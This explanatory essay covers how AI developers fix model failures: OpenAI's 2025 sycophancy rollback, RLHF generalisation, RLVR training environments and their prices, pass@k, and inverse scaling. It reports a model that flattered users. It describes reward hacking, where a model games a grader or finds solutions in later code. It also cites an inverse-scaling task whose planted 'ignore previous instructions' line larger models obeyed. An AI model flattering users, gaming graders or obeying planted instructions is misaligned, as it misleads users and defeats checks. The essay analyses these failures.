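OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings can reveal failures, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

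#### Which tests missed the problem

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat performance. The company then gave it to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using other versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it every day.

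These measures were poorly suited to detecting flattery, because flattery can raise them. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the model, HH, and said it felt off because it praised the user and prolonged conversations too readily. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update anyway.

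#### How OpenAI diagnosed it

The company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

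Several teams then examined what had gone into HH and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, found that the training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly attributes the problem to too much attention to "short-term feedback". The longer account from 2 May is more cautious. It gives what it calls an early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Neither statement describes a version trained without the new reward, which would have shown how much of the flattery that reward caused.

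#### What changed afterwards

Going back to the earlier version, called GG, did not fully eliminate the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The company began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release even if the model's metrics were good, give more weight to staff's impressions, and invite some users to try updates early.

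GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. Since GPT-5 was a new model, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from OpenAI's response to the April update. Some users still had the preference that had misled the training. They found GPT-5 cold and complained that they had lost a friend, and by the end of November OpenAI was letting people choose a friendlier personality.

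### Whether corrections from feedback spread

The argument that engineers remove the errors had as its third premise that training fixes the reported cases and not the ability behind them. The record of RLHF contradicts this for how models respond to people. InstructGPT's responses improved even on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used for training, and contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred them about as often as those who had. Zhou and colleagues also rated 45% of LIMA's answers to 20 prompts unlike its training examples as excellent, close to the 50% for a random sample of prompts.

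*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also offers some theoretical support. It proves a limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new prompts than on its training prompts. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples, so four times as many samples halve it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features, and real systems may not meet either condition.

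How far the gains spread depends on the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Training on academic tasks carried over poorly to customers' requests. InstructGPT's training on customers' prompts had also lowered its scores on academic tasks.

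Human feedback can also spread faults, as it probably did with InstructGPT's hedging. InstructGPT also became better at following harmful instructions, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt asked for offensive text. In April 2025, users' approval of some ChatGPT conversations helped to produce a model so flattering that it praised the idea of a café serving soggy cereal.

Human feedback has a much weaker record of teaching models skills they lack. GPT-4's average exam score barely changed after training on human feedback, so there is little reason to expect that such general feedback would have taught ChatGPT to solve Smith's three-card puzzle. None of these experiments reports both the gain on the training prompts and the gain on equally difficult new ones, so they don't measure how far the gains extend beyond the training prompts.

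## Training on tasks built to cover missing skills

General feedback on answers rarely gives a model a skill it lacks, so developers also have models practise particular kinds of work. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result of each attempt. Much of the practice takes place in training environments. These are simulated workplaces or tools, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, that come with tasks and a grader.

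Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments. They trace this kind of training to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended it to office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

### A spreadsheet task from start to finish

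In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model works in an imitation of Excel and has to turn raw sales data into a pivot table (an automatic summary) that shows revenue by region.

Before anyone builds a task to cover a missing skill, somebody has to notice that models are bad at it. Users may complain, or models may score low on a test of office work such as OpenAI's GDPval, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. For each task, experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Google's product managers can also see how hundreds of millions of people use its spreadsheet and slide programs.

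A low score would not show whether the model had selected the wrong columns, misread the screen or misunderstood what counts as revenue. Each of these faults needs different practice. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a heavy user of AI models may be better than an AI researcher at finding the models' limits.

Software engineers then build the imitation of Excel, which can support hundreds of tasks. Contractors who know the work usually write the tasks. A finance professional might write the request, prepare the sales data and make a correct pivot table to compare attempts against. If a task has no single right answer, the contractor can write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and another language model can use it to score the attempts.

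The grader is hard to get right. If it checks only the totals for each region, the model could add up the sales some other way and type the totals into empty cells, earning full marks without making a pivot table. Getting a high reward without doing the task properly is called reward hacking. On programming tasks, models have done this by finding the solution in later versions of the code. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

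Once the grader works, the model attempts the task many times, and the training program compares the attempts. A common method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. For example, if a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success ends up with 0.75 and each failure with −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

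If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at the start. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73%. With a rate of 0.1%, it is about 6%. Developers may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, and by then the model may sometimes succeed at tasks that were too hard at first.

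This practice may make the model better at pivot tables in general, or only at handling the imitation program and its quirks. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many people use AI to make buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. To find out how broad the improvement is, testers would compare the gain on the practice tasks with the gain on equally hard tasks in the real Excel, with new data. Kourabi and Patel attribute the Excel and PowerPoint improvements that developers advertise to this kind of training, but report no such comparison.

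Programming tasks take less work to write because programmers have already done much of it. SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, started from 450,000 proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. Among other conditions, its automated filters required that at least one test failed before the change and that all the failing tests passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks. Nobody had to write a new grader, but for each task a person had already found a fault, fixed it and written a test for it.

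Developers are correcting a failure when they build practice tasks in response to it, but buying tasks of every kind to supply a longer training run is closer to scaling up training.

### What developers spend

Prices depend on the difficulty of the work and on whether the buyer wants exclusive use, which costs four to five times as much. Some developers also buy records of people at work. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, gives prices for these records. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the rate recruiters advertise to attorneys.

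| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's behaviour in an app | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan | 硅星人 |
| Record of a work task with every step | About 10,000 yuan | 硅星人 |
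| One hour of an attorney's time | $400 | PYMNTS |

The best recent revenue figure for a single supplier is for Mercor, which hires professionals to teach and grade models. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it, or $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 茄子 (2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

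Mercor's revenue covers grading and evaluation as well as environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but that figure also covers more than environments. The best-known figure for environments alone is a planned amount, from a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

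Developers spend far more on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly ten times what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over a year.

Spending on tasks can matter a great deal even when it is a small share of the total, because the tasks determine what the model practises. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a sample calculation. If a model attempts a task 64 times and each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the compute costs $480. Using the task in five training runs brings this to $2,400, more than most tasks cost to make. A developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a careless task may waste thousands training on it. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, which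 also depends heavily on the assumed length of an attempt. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a guess that the compute for a hard programming task might cost from $10 to $1,000.

Buyers have also become more careful. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers now train models with and without the data they buy to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

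### Patel's argument from what developers buy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is not the Patel of SemiAnalysis, thinks these purchases reveal how far AI still is from learning as people do. The argument of Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers pay to train skills into models one by one, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
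2. A model that generalised as people do would learn these skills on the job, so there would be no point in training them in beforehand.
3. The purchases therefore suggest that such a learner is not near.

Patel illustrates the second premise with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes people valuable. The biologist's employer doesn't need one training programme for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

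He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, which encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Today, specialists supply worked examples instead. Millidge sees the effort this requires as a sign that the models "still lack the critical core of learning" that general intelligence would need.

Spending in 2026 supports the first premise, since model makers paid Mercor more in six months of that year than its total revenue for 2025. The second needs qualifying, because people also train for years to become doctors or accountants. But they don't have to practice with every program they might one day use, which is the comparison Patel makes.

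The step to the conclusion is weaker, because companies buy environments for the models they are training now, often on three-month contracts. These purchases show what developers expect to need soon, but they are little evidence of what developers will need in five years. Patel himself expects human-like learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years, and AI that could do nearly all office work to arrive within a decade or two. He is arguing against people who expect such AI much sooner.

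Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning, describes the same practice in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He says that training on the public web gave models broad knowledge, but progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model do well in a specific area of medicine or finance, they may now have to find or generate data for it, remove poor text and duplicates, and reword what remains. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take even more work, because developers have to build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks.

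Ng agrees with Patel that people generalise far better than models from far less practice. But he expects piecemeal improvements, together with models' limited generalisation, to keep progress rapid even without a breakthrough.

### Training once and copying the result

A developer might pay for this training even if its models could learn on the job, because it has to teach the skill only once. Suppose a good copy of an office program costs $300,000, 500 tasks cost $1,000 each, and each task takes $2,400 of compute. The total is $2 million, or 20 cents for each of 10 million users, which is probably cheaper than having every user's copy of the model learn the program separately. If so, the purchases aren't evidence either way about whether the model could have learned by itself.

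Patel accepts the point for common tools such as browsers, but argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, or even to one day's work, and that no developer can train all of these in advance. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a typical job is the same everywhere.

The purchases developers had made by 2026 do not settle this. A company would buy copies of Slack and popular websites if its models could not learn such tools any other way, but also if it only wanted to save its users the trouble of teaching them. A better test would put a model into an unfamiliar workplace, with local rules that appear in no training data, and measure how much it improves over several weeks.

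Others reply that developers are teaching models to do AI research, and that automated researchers could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. He adds that automating research doesn't require teaching models to make PowerPoint slides. But a company may sell slide-making to pay for research, so its decision to teach that skill is little evidence of what it expects. A model also doesn't have to learn like a child to speed up the researchers it works with.

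### Whether varied practice produces general skill

Pretraining on varied text gave models broad knowledge. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that training in enough varied environments might similarly give them a general ability to get things done. Such a model could enter a new situation, take notes and work out what to do without further changes to its parameters.

OpenAI's models provide some support for this. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model as GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. Practice on mathematics and code evidently helped with much else. But OpenAI also increased the compute for reinforcement learning over the same period, so better tasks cannot explain all of the gains.

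Barber and Denain's interviewees said that transfer is uneven. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other abilities. Another interviewee advised building tasks that draw on common skills, so that progress on one helps with the next.

The 2026 results from MaxxBench and Humanity's First Exam also suggest partial transfer. Models kept most of their skill on MaxxBench's altered programming tasks, and the best models did well on the new questions in Humanity's First Exam. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that practice only patches specific failures. They are weaker evidence against Patel's view, because the altered tasks were still programming tasks, the exam questions were short, and neither test required a model to learn a job over time.

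### The case for richer environments

Mechanize's founders argue in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) that the environments are too simple. They compare GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used more compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. The founders attribute the difference mainly to the training data, and think developers will repeat the mistake if they increase compute without improving the environments.

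Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who keeps a company's computer systems running. A model rewarded for passing simple tests learns to write code that passes them. But the engineer also has to prevent security holes, plan for breakdowns and leave the system easy to expand, and a model cannot learn to do these things from a grader that doesn't check for them. The researchers want full-time specialists to spend months building environments that cover the whole job.

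Recent experience supports them on grader quality. According to 硅星人, OpenAI examined 138 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found substantive problems in 59.4% of them. Developers make training tasks from old software changes in much the same way, so similar faults probably affect training too.

Patel's argument is closer to Mechanize's position than it seems. Besiroglu and colleagues say that custom environments are necessary until AI systems can learn by trial and error in the real world, as people do. They also think specialists' knowledge is now the bottleneck. Patel could accept both claims. He doubts that anyone can build an environment for every job, while Mechanize is betting that enough environments can cover most of the valuable work.

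### Whether better environments speed up progress

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that better training environments were unlikely to bring a sudden jump in capabilities, even if poor ones had been holding models back. AI has improved at a fairly steady rate because developers kept finding new advances, each of which felt like a breakthrough to the people involved. Better environments were already one of these advances in late 2024 and 2025. On this view, further improvements to environments sustain the existing trend, which would slow without them.

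The argument also applies when a company moves staff and money into environments, because it takes them from other work that was probably almost as useful. Redwood Research allowed for exceptions, such as a breakthrough in making environments or AI systems that build their own, but did not expect one soon. It still thought that better environments would be a substantial part of progress, and that progress on the existing trend would be fast.

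This is hard to test because spending on expert data rose steeply in 2026, and so did spending on compute, which You estimates is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic. Even if models improved faster than the earlier trend, outsiders could not tell how much of the acceleration came from the environments.

### What pass@k measures

To find out whether RLVR adds abilities or only reliability, researchers usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. They let a model try a problem n times, count the c correct answers, and calculate:

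pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen tries are wrong. Suppose a model tries a problem 10 times and gets it right twice. Its pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the tries, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time, as an invented example with two problems shows:

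| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does far better on a single try. But it no longer solves problem B, which the base model has about an 87% chance of solving at least once in 100 tries.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by RLVR, on problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. The trained versions did better with one or a few tries, but with many tries, up to 1,024 on some tests, the base models caught up and often overtook them. On Minerva, a set of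 science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the base models had reached at least one correct answer by valid steps. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

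They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Training on a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, let models solve problems that their base versions could not.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the training from stalling, they penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer version. Success on a single try rose by about 15% in mathematics and about 55% in logic puzzles. The starting model failed some puzzles however many tries it had, while the trained model solved them reliably.

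The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. ProRL's gains in pass@k were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests pass@k stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model had also already learned from the worked answers of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model. And a model that fails all of a few hundred tries may still have a one-in-a-million chance of success, which longer training can raise if the model learns the necessary steps from easier puzzles.

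A model can also get past this limit with help, as in the 2026 experiment with a teacher's guidance. On the hardest problems, ordinary RLVR lacks a successful attempt for the model to learn from, and guidance supplies one. In the spreadsheet example, a finance professional's worked solution could do the same if the model never managed a pivot table on its own. The new ability would then come partly from the person who supplied the solution and partly from practice.

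On long tasks, reliability is hard to separate from ability. Suppose a job has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the job about once in 70,000 tries, so it would almost certainly fail every try in a test of 1,000 and appear unable to do the job. If practice raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model finishes the job 61% of the time, even though it could already do every step before the practice.

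## Which failures a larger model loses without being corrected

Unlike training on chosen tasks, pretraining a larger model does not require anyone to decide what the model should practise. The larger Olmo 3 model still beat the smaller one at mathematics before either had any extra practice. Supporters of scaling expect many other failures to disappear in the same way.

### The case for scale

Researchers can predict fairly accurately how pretraining loss falls as compute grows. They call these patterns scaling laws. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen uses this one for GPT-3:

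loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the pretraining compute, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took 3,640 units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would give 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%. The formula describes the average loss over all kinds of text, so it doesn't predict which mistakes will disappear.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton concludes that building in human knowledge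 always helps at first but the gains later level off, and that breakthroughs come from scaling up search and learning.

Sutton's argument applies only partly to corrections. He objects to researchers writing their own understanding into a system. When developers build practice tasks, people choose what the model learns, but the model learns it by the general methods he recommends. He is also describing which methods win over decades, and a correction may still be the quickest way to remove a particular error this year. An essay published by Econlib in early 2026 argues that human insight now goes into steering large learning systems instead of encoding intelligence directly. One reader replied that better general learning methods would not refute Sutton.

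Branwen makes a stronger claim about what larger models will learn. He distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, but can then scale each part up. In the strong version, they need only one architecture that scales, and as they train larger networks, more sophisticated behaviour emerges "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data".

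Branwen explains why learning to predict text might be enough to remove a model's failures. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. These steps lower the loss a great deal, but later improvements lower it very little because the remaining errors are rare. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering whether a character in a story is alive would lower it far less. But people predict text better than the models of 2020 did, and Branwen thinks the remaining gap consists of such cases, which require logic or knowledge of cause and effect. If so, a model that closed the gap would have to learn these things, even if nobody had noticed its mistakes.

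A large network could memorise the answers to sums instead of working them out. Branwen argues that this works for a small collection of sums but becomes unwieldy as the collection grows, until the simplest way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic.

Branwen also gives reasons for doubt. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that scaling was working, but he answered "I don't know" when he asked himself what future models would learn.

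### Failures that disappeared with size

To test whether size alone removes a failure, researchers need recorded failures and models that differ in little besides size. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected such failures by offering money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The organisers chose 11 winners from 99 submissions (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

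Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave these tasks to four versions of Google's PaLM, ranging from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, using the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest version took more than 10,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest, and more than four times as much as any model in the contest. Google published PaLM in April 2022, before the contestants submitted their tasks, so it could not have trained the model to do well on them.

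PaLM's performance still declined steadily as the model got larger on only four of the 11 tasks. It improved steadily on one. On the other six, it got worse at first and then better, which the researchers call U-shaped scaling.

In one of these six tasks, a model must express 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Small models guess, while medium-sized ones in several families choose 93786.33, apparently because they have learned the perhaps easier task of rounding to two decimal places. The largest PaLM model usually avoided this mistake. Wei and colleagues suggest that most of the contest's tasks contain a distractor task like this, which models learn before the real one, but they did not test this explanation.

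McKenzie and colleagues also obtained some results for GPT-4. The table compares them with PaLM's.

| Task | PaLM as size increased | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a bet by its odds, when the outcome was lucky or unlucky | Worse, then much better | Did well |
| Rounding to significant digits | Worse, then much better | No result |
| Solving simple equations after repetitive examples | Steadily better | Nearly perfect |
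| Deciding whether a logical conclusion follows | Worse, then partly recovered | Nearly perfect |
| Choosing the information that would help to answer a question | Steadily worse | Did well |
| Giving a famous saying a different ending | Worse, with a slight recovery | Worse than guessing |

On the equations and the logic questions, GPT-4 was nearly perfect both with and without training on human feedback, so that training can't explain the success. The model's size may not fully explain it either, because OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data. The correct answer to every logic question was yes, so a model that always answered yes would have earned full marks.

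PaLM is the better evidence for the effect of scale because its versions shared a training method. Even so, recovery didn't always eliminate the failure, since the largest version still did no better than the smallest on several of the U-shaped tasks.

### Failures that grew with size

The saying in the last row shows why a larger model can do worse. The task is to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy", but a model that has learned the proverb well puts a high probability on "fonder". GPT-4 did worse on this task than every GPT-3 model in the comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly attributes some inverse scaling to wrong answers that are more probable as text than the right ones.

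Besides memorised text, McKenzie and colleagues identify three causes. A model may imitate human mistakes in its training data, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or pick up an accidental pattern from the examples in the prompt. They expect larger models eventually to stop doing the easier task and following accidental patterns. They find it harder to predict whether larger models will stop repeating memorised text and imitating mistakes, because training a model to predict text rewards both.

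Some failures appear only once a model is capable enough to make them. In one task, the model is asked to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. The last sentence is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. Very small models couldn't capitalise the sentences. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, then became more likely to obey the planted instruction. Training models to follow instructions may have made this worse, since the large models that did worst had all been trained this way. Such training made models more helpful in general, but it also made them worse at copying out a sentence that contained a spelling mistake, which larger models were already more likely to get wrong.

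Among more recent models, smaller ones also sometimes beat larger ones. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models that can read pictures, from four families, on 29,386 questions each. They divided standard benchmarks into narrower categories and used these to compare every smaller model with every larger one in its family. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). For example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 84% of a set of jigsaw puzzles, while one with 32 billion solved 62%.

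The largest models still had the best or nearly the best overall scores on most benchmarks. Some reversals were probably due to chance. Saxena and colleagues searched thousands of comparisons, and only about a third of the 375 reversals would pass an ordinary significance test even before correcting for that search. Models in the same family may also differ in training data or in how they process pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate size as well as PaLM does. But 13 categories showed reversals in at least three of the four families, which suggests that the kind of task also matters.

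Larger models also do worse than smaller ones on some individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. The small models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the large ones 41.5%. The researchers selected the problems because the small models did better on them, which probably exaggerates the gap.

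Giving a model more compute when it answers can also make its answers worse. In an example from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had to count the games in a prompt that mentioned a board game, a video game and some irrelevant percentages. It answered 2 without extended reasoning, but after a long chain of reasoning it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

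If size removes some failures abruptly and makes others worse, it may seem odd that the average loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation that rests on three assumptions:

1. A network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, such as a fact or a method of addition, and it has either learned a piece or not.
2. The network learns the most useful pieces first, and a larger network learns more of them.
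3. A few pieces are useful very often and most are useful rarely, following a power law.

Suppose that the k-th most useful skill helps to predict a randomly chosen piece of text with probability p_k:

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If each piece of text needs only one skill, a network that has learned the first n skills makes avoidable errors only on text that needs one of the others. Adding up their probabilities gives:

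avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network learns, n, is proportional to its size, so the loss also falls as a power of size. Each skill appears suddenly, but there are so many that the average loss looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial problem that satisfies these assumptions. It had 500 small tasks, each of which was to classify the sum of three chosen digits as odd or even. Some tasks came up much more often than others. Larger networks solved more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Networks abruptly began to solve each task once they were large enough, while the average loss across tasks followed a power law.

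The results for real language are less clear. The researchers examined the Pythia models, which differ in size but learned from the same text. The loss of the first six models fell as a power law with α of about 0.083, but the seventh did not fit. At that rate, halving the loss would take more than 4,000 times as many parameters. Predictions of some words improved suddenly at a certain size, but most improved gradually, so either they depend on many skills or knowledge doesn't come in separate pieces. The researchers also used a program to sort a small model's correct predictions into apparent skills. The frequencies of these skills fell with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, which is within the method's large margin of error.

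The model also treats skills as independent, although multiplication presumably builds on addition. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

### How corrections can produce the same curve

Engineers who fix failures one by one could produce the same curve. As a hypothetical example, suppose the k-th most common kind of failure occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5). Assume also that engineers fix the kinds in order, starting with the most common, and that each fix works completely and doesn't affect any other kind.

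The shares must add up to 1, so the k-th most common kind accounts for k^(−1.5) / 2.612 of all failures. The most common kind accounts for 38%.

| Kinds of failure fixed | Failures remaining | Share of the original failures removed by the latest fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.001% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of fixes cuts the remaining failures to about a third. This is the formula from Michaud and colleagues with α = 0.5, except that n counts fixes by engineers instead of skills a larger network has learned. A smooth curve alone is therefore not enough to determine whether failures fell because of scale or because of correction.

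The numbers depend heavily on how concentrated the failures are. With an α of 0.083, as in the Pythia models, more than half of the failures would remain after 1,000 fixes. The table would overstate the remaining failures if one fix removed several kinds, and understate them if fixes caused new failures, as OpenAI's early training on human feedback did.

The order in which failures disappear can help show whether somebody corrected them. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the first failures to disappear are those fixed by the skills that most often help to predict the training text. Engineers are more likely to start with the failures users complain about. Few web pages require counting the letters in a word, but many people have tested chatbots on it. If models stopped miscounting letters long before they learned other skills that are needed just as rarely in text, it would be a sign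 that somebody had corrected the miscounting.

### Why scale may leave unpredictable errors

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats errors as gaps in coverage. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines all possible tasks as points on a line. The AI system knows the answers at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. The true answers wander randomly, so a task far from any known point is risky. For a task at position x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is:

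error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error in the middle of a gap rises from 0.5 to 2 as the length of the gap grows from 2 to 8.

A larger model has more known points per unit of length, a density Gans calls λ. If the points fall at random, the average error over all tasks is 1/(3λ), so doubling the density halves it. But the gaps remain just as uneven relative to each other. Gans compares them to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the longer one. Doubling the supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. A user who doesn't know where the gaps are will therefore keep running into surprising errors, although smaller ones.

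Developers can also close the longest gaps, for instance by collecting data for the tasks on which users report failures. Gans calls this regularity, and it is close to correction. The average error then depends on how unevenly the gaps are spaced:

average error = (1 + CV²) / (6λ)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. It is 1 for randomly placed points and 0 for evenly spaced ones. Perfectly even spacing would halve the error, as would doubling the density.

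Gans concludes that after a lot of scaling, "closing the remaining holes becomes the high-leverage move". This follows if scale is measured by the number of points added, because each new point matters less when there are already many. If scale is measured in doublings, the trade-off stays the same, because each doubling still halves the error. So whether developers should switch to correction depends on the cost of further scaling.

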